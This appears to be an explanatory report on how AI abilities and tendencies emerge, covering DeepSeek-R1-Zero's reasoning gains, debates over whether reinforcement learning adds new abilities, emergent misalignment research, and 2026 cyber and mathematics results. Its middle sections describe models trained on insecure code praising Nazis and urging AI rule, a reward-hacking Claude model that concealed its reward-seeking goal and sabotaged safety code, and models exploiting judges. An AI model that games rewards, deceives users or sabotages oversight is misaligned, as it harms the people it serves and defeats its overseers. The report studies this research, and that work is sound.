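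DeepSeek presents the aha moment as a sudden change in how the model reasons. The overall count of words like "wait" rose gradually, but "wait" itself was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after update 8,000. At update 8,200, however, the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and they say accuracy and length both jumped as a result. Some of the increase in "wait" may have the same cause, since a longer limit leaves more room for second attempts.

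The researchers had hoped that the model would find its own ways of reasoning, but they published this expectation together with the results. They had also seen the method fail on base models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which made no real progress on the AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. But size was not the only thing that mattered. Qwen2-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME after about 10,000 updates with this method, while its ordinary post-trained version scored 7.9 percent. Qwen2-Math-7B came out before o1, so it could not have copied o1's reasoning.

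DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, a drawback for anyone who wants to monitor a model through its chain of thought. To build DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable solutions. This version scored only 59 percent on the AIME after the first rounds of training, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Further training raised the score to 79.8 percent.

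The reinforcement learning cost much less than pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips, or $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. Including DeepSeek-R1 and its training examples, the total was $294,000. The base model cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. These figures exclude DeepSeek's preliminary experiments with a smaller model.

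### Giving the base model more attempts

A model that solves 16 percent of problems on one attempt may be able to solve many more if it can keep trying. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this idea to ask whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is:

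pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 20 percent, but pass@5 is 1 − 56 ÷ 252, or 78 percent.

A model can score higher than another on pass@1 but lower on pass@*k* when *k* is large. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5 percent of attempts, and that after training it solves the first on 90 percent and the second never. Its pass@1 rises from 5 to 45 percent. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only the first.

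Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on a set of 821 olympiad-style problems it had not trained on.

| GRPO updates | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
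| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model much more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but narrowed the range of problems it could solve at all. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. DeepSeek's own researchers had noticed a similar trend in 2024 on a smaller set of tests.

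The evidence that base models catch up with trained models is stronger than the evidence that they overtake them. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on the 821 problems, three of the trained models were slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts. On an easier set of 500 problems, all six were. A short period of training seems to leave the range of solvable problems about the same, and longer training with these methods seems to narrow it.

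Luck is another possible explanation. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model with 1,024 attempts could hit the right one by accident. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could sometimes get right without any working, and saw much the same trend in the rest. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems, and for five of six AIME problems they found at least one valid solution by the base model. Their standard may have been generous, because one of the two solutions printed in the paper as correct contains two addition errors, each of 100, that cancel out. The programming results, where the base models also caught up, are more convincing because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck.

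### Self-checking in base models

The solution with the cancelling errors comes from a base model without any reinforcement learning. The problem is to find how many residents of a town own all four of the listed items. The model's first calculation gives a negative number. It notes that this is impossible and tries again, gets the equation 900 = 1924, rejects that too, and reaches the right answer with a third approach. Yue and colleagues picked this solution from 2,048 attempts, so it is not typical of the model, but it shows that a base model can produce the kind of self-correction that DeepSeek admired in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

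*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that also found backtracking and verification in base models, and a third which concluded that reasoning models mainly learn when to use them. It also describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers started a base model's answer with a short cue from its training data, such as "Alright" for Qwen3, and recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. A single word can't teach a model mathematics, so this strongly suggests that reinforcement learning elicits ability the base model already has.

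### The case for new abilities

These results don't settle what happened in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Yue and colleagues did not test. Its base model was over 20 times as large as the largest they examined, and its training lasted 10,400 updates, compared with 450 in their longest run. They left open whether much longer training would take a model beyond what its base model can do. When they sampled 32 answers per question during training instead of 8, the trained model did slightly better when allowed many attempts, though the base model still overtook it. Their programming results also include a problem that the trained model solved and the base model didn't.

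Part of the disagreement is about what counts as already having an ability. Yue and colleagues concede that with enough attempts even random typing would produce a correct proof, so the number of attempts has to be realistic. In most tests, they set the limit between 128 and 1,024 attempts.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how training could go beyond any such limit. Reinforcement learning can't reward a solution that the model never produces, but it can make the model better at individual steps by rewarding it on easier problems. Suppose a hard problem takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 95 percent, the model will solve the hard one about 21 percent of the time. The study reports theoretical and experimental support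 for this account, and concludes that the resulting chains of reasoning were absent from the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disagrees with Yue and colleagues.

This argument also weakens another piece of evidence from Yue and colleagues. They found that a base model assigns low perplexity to the trained model's solutions, and inferred that it could have written them itself. But they checked only two problems, and perplexity is an average over all the tokens in a solution, so a few very unlikely ones barely raise it. If the base model gives 995 tokens of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.9 and the five crucial ones a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 1.15, compared with 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9. Yet the chance of the base model choosing all five crucial tokens is one in a thousand trillion.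 The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", describes the gain in the same way.

For models of up to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training, the evidence favours elicitation. It is plausible that longer training does more, given the arithmetic of combined steps, but nobody has yet shown this for a model as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Testing this would require giving DeepSeek-V3-Base hundreds of attempts at each problem that DeepSeek-R1-Zero solves.

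### Testing a base model for abilities to come

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a base model can already do, a developer can look for dangerous abilities before this training begins. The developer gives the model several hundred attempts at each task and treats a single success as a warning. This would have worked for Qwen2.5-7B, which looked weak at olympiad problems with one attempt and strong with 256. But the developer couldn't have used the result to predict how good the trained model would be. That model solved only 28 percent of the problems on its first attempt, while the base model solved 69 percent with many attempts.

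Failure on every attempt is harder to interpret. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, a test with 1,024 attempts will miss the ability about a third of the time. Training can make use of such rare successes, because with 16 answers per question, about 160 out of 10,000 questions of that difficulty would produce at least one correct answer to learn from. If training builds long solutions out of steps learned separately, no practical number of attempts by the base model will reveal the resulting ability.

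Other kinds of training can go further than reinforcement learning on the same base model. Qwen2.5-32B reached 47 percent on the 2024 AIME when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, and 72.6 percent when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on solutions written with DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model stayed ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. So even a perfect estimate of what reinforcement learning could bring out of a model would understate what the model could do if its users can train it on a stronger model's answers.

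A more reliable test is to carry out the later training and examine the result. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero this cost around 3 percent as much as the base model, so a company that can afford the pretraining can usually afford the test. But other people who obtain the base model can usually afford this training too, and they may train it on different problems. The method also needs a program that can check for success, which exists for contest mathematics but not for tasks like writing. DeepSeek trained on such tasks for only a few hundred steps because models learned to exploit the judge.

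## Emergent misalignment and the prediction of behaviour

DeepSeek's models learned to exploit the judge that scored their writing. This case concerns a model's tendencies, while the earlier ones were mostly about a system's capabilities. The difference matters because a chat model may be able to write cruel or deceptive answers but almost never do so. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that a small amount of further training had changed a model's tendencies far beyond the task in the training data. They called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that works against the people a system is supposed to help. *Nature* published a version of their paper in 2026.

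### The insecure code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes the training set as containing 6,000 of these requests, with answers that did not mention the flaws even though the users seemed to be beginners who might run the code. Betley and colleagues then asked GPT-4o open questions unrelated to programming. Many of its answers were ordinary, but in others it wrote that AIs should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice, or expressed admiration for leading Nazis.

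The rate varied by question. According to the blogger thezvi in *On Emergent Misalignment*, it was about 50 percent when the researchers asked what the model would do as ruler of the world. Among models other than GPT-4o, the effect was strongest in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. Two months later, in a talk on the project titled *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) reported substantially higher rates in GPT-4.1.

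Betley and colleagues also varied the training data to find out what caused the change. The table combines their results with later ones from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which repeated some of the tests with questions worded or formatted like the training examples.

| Training data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | When questions resemble the training data |
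|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, flaw not disclosed | yes | more often |
| Secure code | almost none | almost none |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a legitimate purpose | almost none | 7.1% in GPT-4.1, 0.3% in GPT-4o |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | almost none | – |
| Number sequences that include 666 and 911 | – | yes |

The second and third rows are the most informative. The model trained on legitimate requests was trained on the same insecure code as the first model, so the code alone can't explain the difference. The result depends on whether the answer deceives the user. The fourth row shows that the training didn't simply remove GPT-4o's safeguards, and the model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests.

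Weaker models showed much less of the effect. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans suggests that a model can learn about malice from an example only if it recognises the flaw and recognises that the user didn't ask for it. Bad advice in plain language is easier to recognise than insecure code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time after training on such advice, compared with 6 percent for a larger Qwen model trained on insecure code. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters gave some misaligned answers after training on bad advice.

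### What researchers expected

Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident. They had trained the models for an earlier project on whether a model can describe behaviour it has learned. When the researchers asked these models to rate their own alignment with human values, the ratings were low, so the team checked whether they were accurate.

Before publishing, the team that found emergent misalignment showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans. This is better evidence of surprise than exists for GPT-3 or the hide-and-seek agents, because accounts of what people expected in those cases come mostly from people who already knew the outcome. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy,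 Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* calls the survey pre-registered and says that experts failed to predict the result. Evans described it to 80,000 Hours as "a little survey", so it can't establish what the whole field thought.

Some people said afterwards that the result was obvious. One of them arguably deserved partial credit, because he had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, but he admitted that he was still surprised. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted the result, and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. If training a model to write bad code also makes it hostile, then the model has probably learned to treat good code and good conduct as parts of the same thing, so strengthening one may strengthen the other.

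### A character the model already had

The leading explanation for emergent misalignment is that a language model learns many characters from its training text, and that fine-tuning makes a malicious one more prominent. A simplified calculation shows how this explanation might work and where it falls short.

Suppose the assistant could be one of three characters. The helpful one puts hidden flaws in 1 percent of its programs, and the malicious one in 50 percent. The third is helpful about everything except code, where it always adds a flaw. Before fine-tuning, the malicious character is a thousand times less likely than the helpful one, and the third is a million times less likely. Each insecure program multiplies the odds of the malicious character over the helpful one by 50, so after two programs the malicious character is 2.5 times as likely as the helpful one. But each program also doubles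 the odds of the third character over the malicious one, so after ten programs those two are about equally likely. After 6,000 programs, the model should write flawed code but be helpful otherwise.

Evans points out one reason the malice spreads beyond insecure code: the training data contain no examples of good behaviour on other tasks to prevent it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. Fine-tuning also changes a model in small steps and does not calculate probabilities. In Evans's measurements, insecure code and misaligned answers increased together, gradually and from early in training. Anyone tracking the model's answers to the right questions would have been surprised by the kind of behaviour, but would not have seen a sudden jump.

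Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity increased most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened them while the model wrote its answers.

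In ordinary text, the most influential feature, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions better behaved. Among the models the researchers compared, its activity also separated all the misaligned ones from all the aligned ones. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm, which may be why some of the answers read like a comic villain's.

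They found further support when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, and it too became misaligned. A reward is a single number, so it can't show the model how a villain talks the way a few thousand written examples might. The model must therefore have had much of the character already. A version without safety training sometimes wrote in its chain of thought about taking on a "bad boy persona".

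### Learning to cheat in training

Training on deliberately insecure code is artificial, but in November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect under conditions closer to the company's normal work. As 80,000 Hours describes the experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train a Claude model on programming tasks, some of which had a loophole that gave a full score without solving the task. As the model learned to exploit these loopholes, which is called reward hacking, it also began to behave badly in ways unrelated to programming. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in its chain of thought that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful and harmless. When the researchers used it on the code for an actual safety project, it tried to sabotage the work.

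OpenAI's experiment with reward hacking had a milder result. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment on their main set of questions, but they did find more deception, more sabotage of oversight, and greater activity in the toxic persona feature. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compares training runs and finds that misalignment rose only in those where the model learned to cheat.

Anthropic greatly reduced the effect with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt states that cheating is allowed on these tasks, so a model that cheats is doing nothing wrong. The principle is the same as in the control where users ask for insecure code. The method probably doesn't work by making the model see cheating as compatible with good behaviour, although that is the obvious explanation. *Shallow Beliefs* describes a test in which researchers taught a model this belief another way, by training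 it on synthetic documents. The model then stated the belief when asked and defended it in debate, but its misalignment still spread once it learned to cheat.

### What standard tests miss

Dubiński and colleagues found that after several treatments that seem to remove misalignment, it still appears under certain conditions. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

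They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions. When it was asked to write its answers as Python strings, the rate was 25 percent. This fits Evans's account, since the data included good behaviour outside the code and the misalignment appeared mainly in code-like answers. The result is worrying for developers, whose training data usually mix a few bad examples with many good ones.

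Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for them. Given that prompt again, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6 percent of the time if a different model had written the training answers, and 11.6 percent of the time if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. The second arrangement is closer to reinforcement learning, so the problem may be smaller in Anthropic's version, but they did not test it.

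Researchers also disagree about how to measure the effect. Usually another language model scores each answer for alignment, and the researchers count the answers that score below a threshold. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate changes substantially with a different judge or threshold, and that a general loss of ability can be counted as misalignment. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* reports that a GPT-4o judge found the fine-tuned model's answers far more human than GPT-4o's, and argues that training had damaged the model's restraint. That could explain some rude answers, but it fits poorly with a model that still refuses most harmful requests.

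The ease of repair may also be exaggerated. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment to 0.1 percent with about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reported very fast recovery at first, but traced most of it to a difference in length between the good and bad training answers. After the researchers matched the lengths, models could switch repeatedly between the two kinds of behaviour. Emergent misalignment itself replicated in their experiments, though it depended heavily on minor properties of the data.

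### Predictions made from the explanations

An explanation devised after a result is more valuable if it also predicts new cases correctly. An early test of this kind concerned the theory, held by some commentators, that fine-tuning had reversed the specific prohibitions OpenAI trained into GPT-4o. If so, a base model, which lacks that training, should not be affected. thezvi proposed this experiment and reported that Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, had estimated an 85 percent chance that a base model would become misaligned. Evans later found that base models are affected at least as much as chat models, so the theory was wrong, or at least unnecessary.

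Researchers have since tried to predict where misalignment will show up. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on the training examples and on 822 test prompts before any fine-tuning. The closer a prompt's activity was to the average for the training examples, the worse the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation is strong, but averaging prompts in groups of up to 20 and reporting the best layer of each network both make it look stronger. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activity before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

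Li and colleagues argue that their result refutes the idea of a malicious character, because models simply told to be evil did not show the same pattern overall. But in Olmo, one of the four models they compared, the correlation was nearly the same with an evil prompt (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). A character that appears mainly in familiar surroundings, as in the fishing example, would also fit their data. Their evidence against a single internal switch for misalignment is stronger. They identified a direction in Olmo's internal activity that went with misalignment after training on insecure code. When they removed that direction from a version trained on bad medical advice, its misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent.

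Before training on a dataset, developers want to know whether it will make a model behave badly. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests such predictions with more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery and reward hacking. A forecaster's score is how often it ranks a case where the behaviour increased above one where it didn't, so random guessing gets 0.5. Leading language models did poorly when asked directly, and the best scored 0.653.

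Chen and colleagues' own forecaster scored 0.801 on unseen datasets and on models stronger than any it had learned from. A language model reads the dataset and rates how coherently the dataset pushes towards each kind of bad behaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with how common the behaviour is and how often the model already shows it. The formula relies almost entirely on the highest rating for any of the 16 behaviours, even when predicting a different one. Chen and colleagues included this measure because of the earlier finding that a broad character drives the effect, so its success is evidence that this explanation is useful for prediction.

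The forecasts are still rough. About 22 percent of the test cases showed an increase, so a forecaster who always answered 22 percent would have a Brier score of 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.134 for the actual forecasts. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) also gives rough estimates. Its method predicted that an unintended behaviour would appear in 23 percent of a model's answers, but the rate after training was 63 percent. Simple checks of the training text had predicted none.

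Chen and colleagues measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they removed suspicious examples from a real training set, models usually did better on those questions but improved little in open conversation. They tested fine-tuning on written examples, not reinforcement learning, the method by which Anthropic's model learned to cheat. Their forecaster also learned from hundreds of earlier cases of spreading misalignment, and it predicts only the 16 behaviours on their list. No such cases existed in early 2025, so the researchers in the survey had to judge without them.

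## Cybersecurity and mathematics in the frontier models of 2026

In the emergent misalignment experiments, researchers changed the behaviour of finished models by training them on a few thousand extra examples. In 2026, by contrast, two striking abilities appeared in the largest models during ordinary development. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview carried out long simulated attacks on computer networks, and an unreleased OpenAI model solved open mathematical problems. Researchers had been testing models for both abilities for at least a year, so the types of ability were not surprising. It is less clear whether they emerged earlier than expected, or abruptly.

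### Skills that Anthropic did not aim for

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first limited access to a group of companies and open-source developers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to find and exploit software flaws. They think these skills came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision.

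This is plausible, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it take much the same knowledge. It is also hard to check, because only Anthropic knows how much security material the training data contained, and the word "explicitly" is consistent with a lot of it.

The change from earlier models is better documented. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment. They also ran both models on about 7,000 parts of open-source programs and graded the worst failure each model could cause in each part on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached grade 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten programs.

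Mythos Preview got close to full marks on most of Anthropic's existing tests, so the team asked it to look for unknown flaws in widely used software, which it could not have memorised from its training data. One flaw it found had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Developers had patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws by the time Anthropic published its account, and the company kept the details of the rest secret, so outsiders had to take most of these claims on trust.

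### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

Independent evidence came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models' cybersecurity skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over this network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to do it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

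AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy from later in the model's development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results. The table shows how often each model took over The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, a second network that includes industrial control systems.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
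| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |

Ten attempts are too few for small differences to mean much. A model with a 45 percent success rate would succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and in six or more about as often. Luck could therefore explain the difference between the two checkpoints on The Last Ones. The Cooling Tower results are better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger.

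Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed 22. This is a moderate improvement in steps, but the share of attempts that completed the whole attack rose from zero to three in ten. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown how all-or-nothing scoring produces such jumps. Here the all-or-nothing score matters in practice, because an attacker who wants control of the whole network has to finish the attack.

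The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones. The models had network access from the start, nobody was defending the networks, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the scores may be too low, because AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, when performance was still improving.

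AISI also uses a separate set of shorter, self-contained problems to track how long a task can be, in expert working time, before models' success rate falls below 80 percent. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the length was about 16 minutes. After a year, that would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of both trends.

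The February estimate is useful because AISI made it before it had these results, although it stayed internal until May. AISI warns that its curve describes past models and is not a forecast. It is unclear how far the two new models were above the curve, because they solved nearly all of the longest problems. Only six problems take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had timed few people on them.

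### Ahead of which trend

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, responded to the excitement about Mythos Preview by arguing that it was close to the existing trend on a general index of AI capability. If so, it was roughly the model people should have expected in spring 2026.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

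Marcus and Epoch can both be right. If a general index gives equal weight to ten fields, a model that is seven months ahead in one and on trend in the other nine will be only 0.7 months ahead overall, which nobody would notice. Pretraining loss hides changes in single abilities for the same reason. Marcus's point is good evidence against a sudden rise in the model's overall ability, but weak evidence that its cybersecurity skills were on trend.

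The evidence for a break is also weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Epoch found that after Anthropic's announcement, 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws at 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for flaws, so people may have found more mainly because they searched more. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was much better than the earlier tools.

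GPT-5.5 came out within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes it as almost as good as Mythos at carrying out an attack. Two companies reached this level at nearly the same time, which suggests that the skills came from general progress across the industry rather than something peculiar to one training run. This fits Anthropic's account of the skills as a by-product. It also suggests that they were surprising mostly in their timing, which differed from expectations by a few months. Their abruptness was probably surprising too, because the ability to exploit flaws improved so much between two Anthropic models.

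### From literature searches to open problems

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found published solutions that the owner of a website about these problems didn't know. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, thought at the time that AI was most useful for tedious work such as searching the literature. He knew of only isolated examples of AI making progress on difficult problems.

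More examples soon followed. In December 2025, the mathematician Johannes Schmitt credited GPT-5 with solving an open problem without human help (The Decoder, *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*). In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, had once tried to disprove it and failed.

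On 1 August, OpenAI published ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It said each cost less than $2,000 at an existing model's prices, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. OpenAI also claimed that nobody had made progress on any of the main problems for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. The mathematics could still be correct, but the model had built on more prior work than OpenAI had suggested.

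In September, OpenAI said that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training. Pachocki's account in OpenAI's November essay on perplexity makes the change sound abrupt. Researchers had been giving their models open problems for over a year. After they upgraded to a model with a lower prediction loss, solutions appeared "one after another in a single Slack thread", including some to questions the researchers had long thought about.

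Pachocki doesn't name the model or say when the upgrade took place, so it is hard to match his account with the published results. He also doesn't compare the model with earlier ones on the same problems with the same amount of computing, which OpenAI would have to do to show that one upgrade made the difference. Progress looks more gradual in the public record than in his account, with one result each in December and May, ten in August and over a hundred in September. These numbers are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI chose the ten results for publication and may have posed more problems to later models.

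Scores on a fixed set of problems should be easier to compare, but they stop being informative once models solve nearly all of them. OpenAI says this had happened with its existing mathematics benchmarks, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Epoch AI explains that a benchmark can reach that point with scores below 100 percent, because mistakes in some of its problems can make a perfect score impossible.

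### Checking the 722 manuscripts

To replace the old benchmarks, OpenAI expanded its tests and gave its unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 families of related results. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the results include solutions to hundreds of open questions.

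OpenAI made its first corrections a day later, withdrawing three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revising fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42 percent of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A Lean proof rules out a sign error but doesn't show whether the result is new or important. The other results depend on human referees, who work much more slowly than the model.

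The collection includes claims about famous problems, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science, a 1940s question about operator algebras, and a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). Mathematicians had not confirmed these claims when OpenAI published them, and the independent advisory group the company had consulted had not endorsed the findings.

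OpenAI's best-known claim, from September, is that it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Many people consider the solution credible, although it has not yet been formally recognized, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI took up the problem after hearing that other researchers were close to solving it, and reportedly used 10,000 AI agents and spent millions of dollars. One of those researchers, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, said that OpenAI had followed the same route as he and his colleague. Some people accused OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools, which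 the company strongly denies.

The timing of this result therefore depended on the model's ability, on people having already found a promising approach, and on a company's decision to spend a great deal on it. Tao, whom Willison quotes, warned that even a rumour about someone's research can now set off a massive AI effort on the same problem. DeepMind's entry into Go had upset forecasts in the same way.

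### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose behaviour is closely tied to the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, if the hypothesis is true, it gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had worked with Buckmaster on the fluid equations, published a proof he had developed with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper.

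Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year and are almost always wrong, but this one passed a thorough check within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain the Lean language and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certifies that the proof is correct. The first step was to check that the code proves the right statement, since a wording error could turn a hard theorem into an easy one. Experts had already written the hypothesis into the library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors, and several checking programs written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these programs have themselves been formally proven never to accept a false proof.

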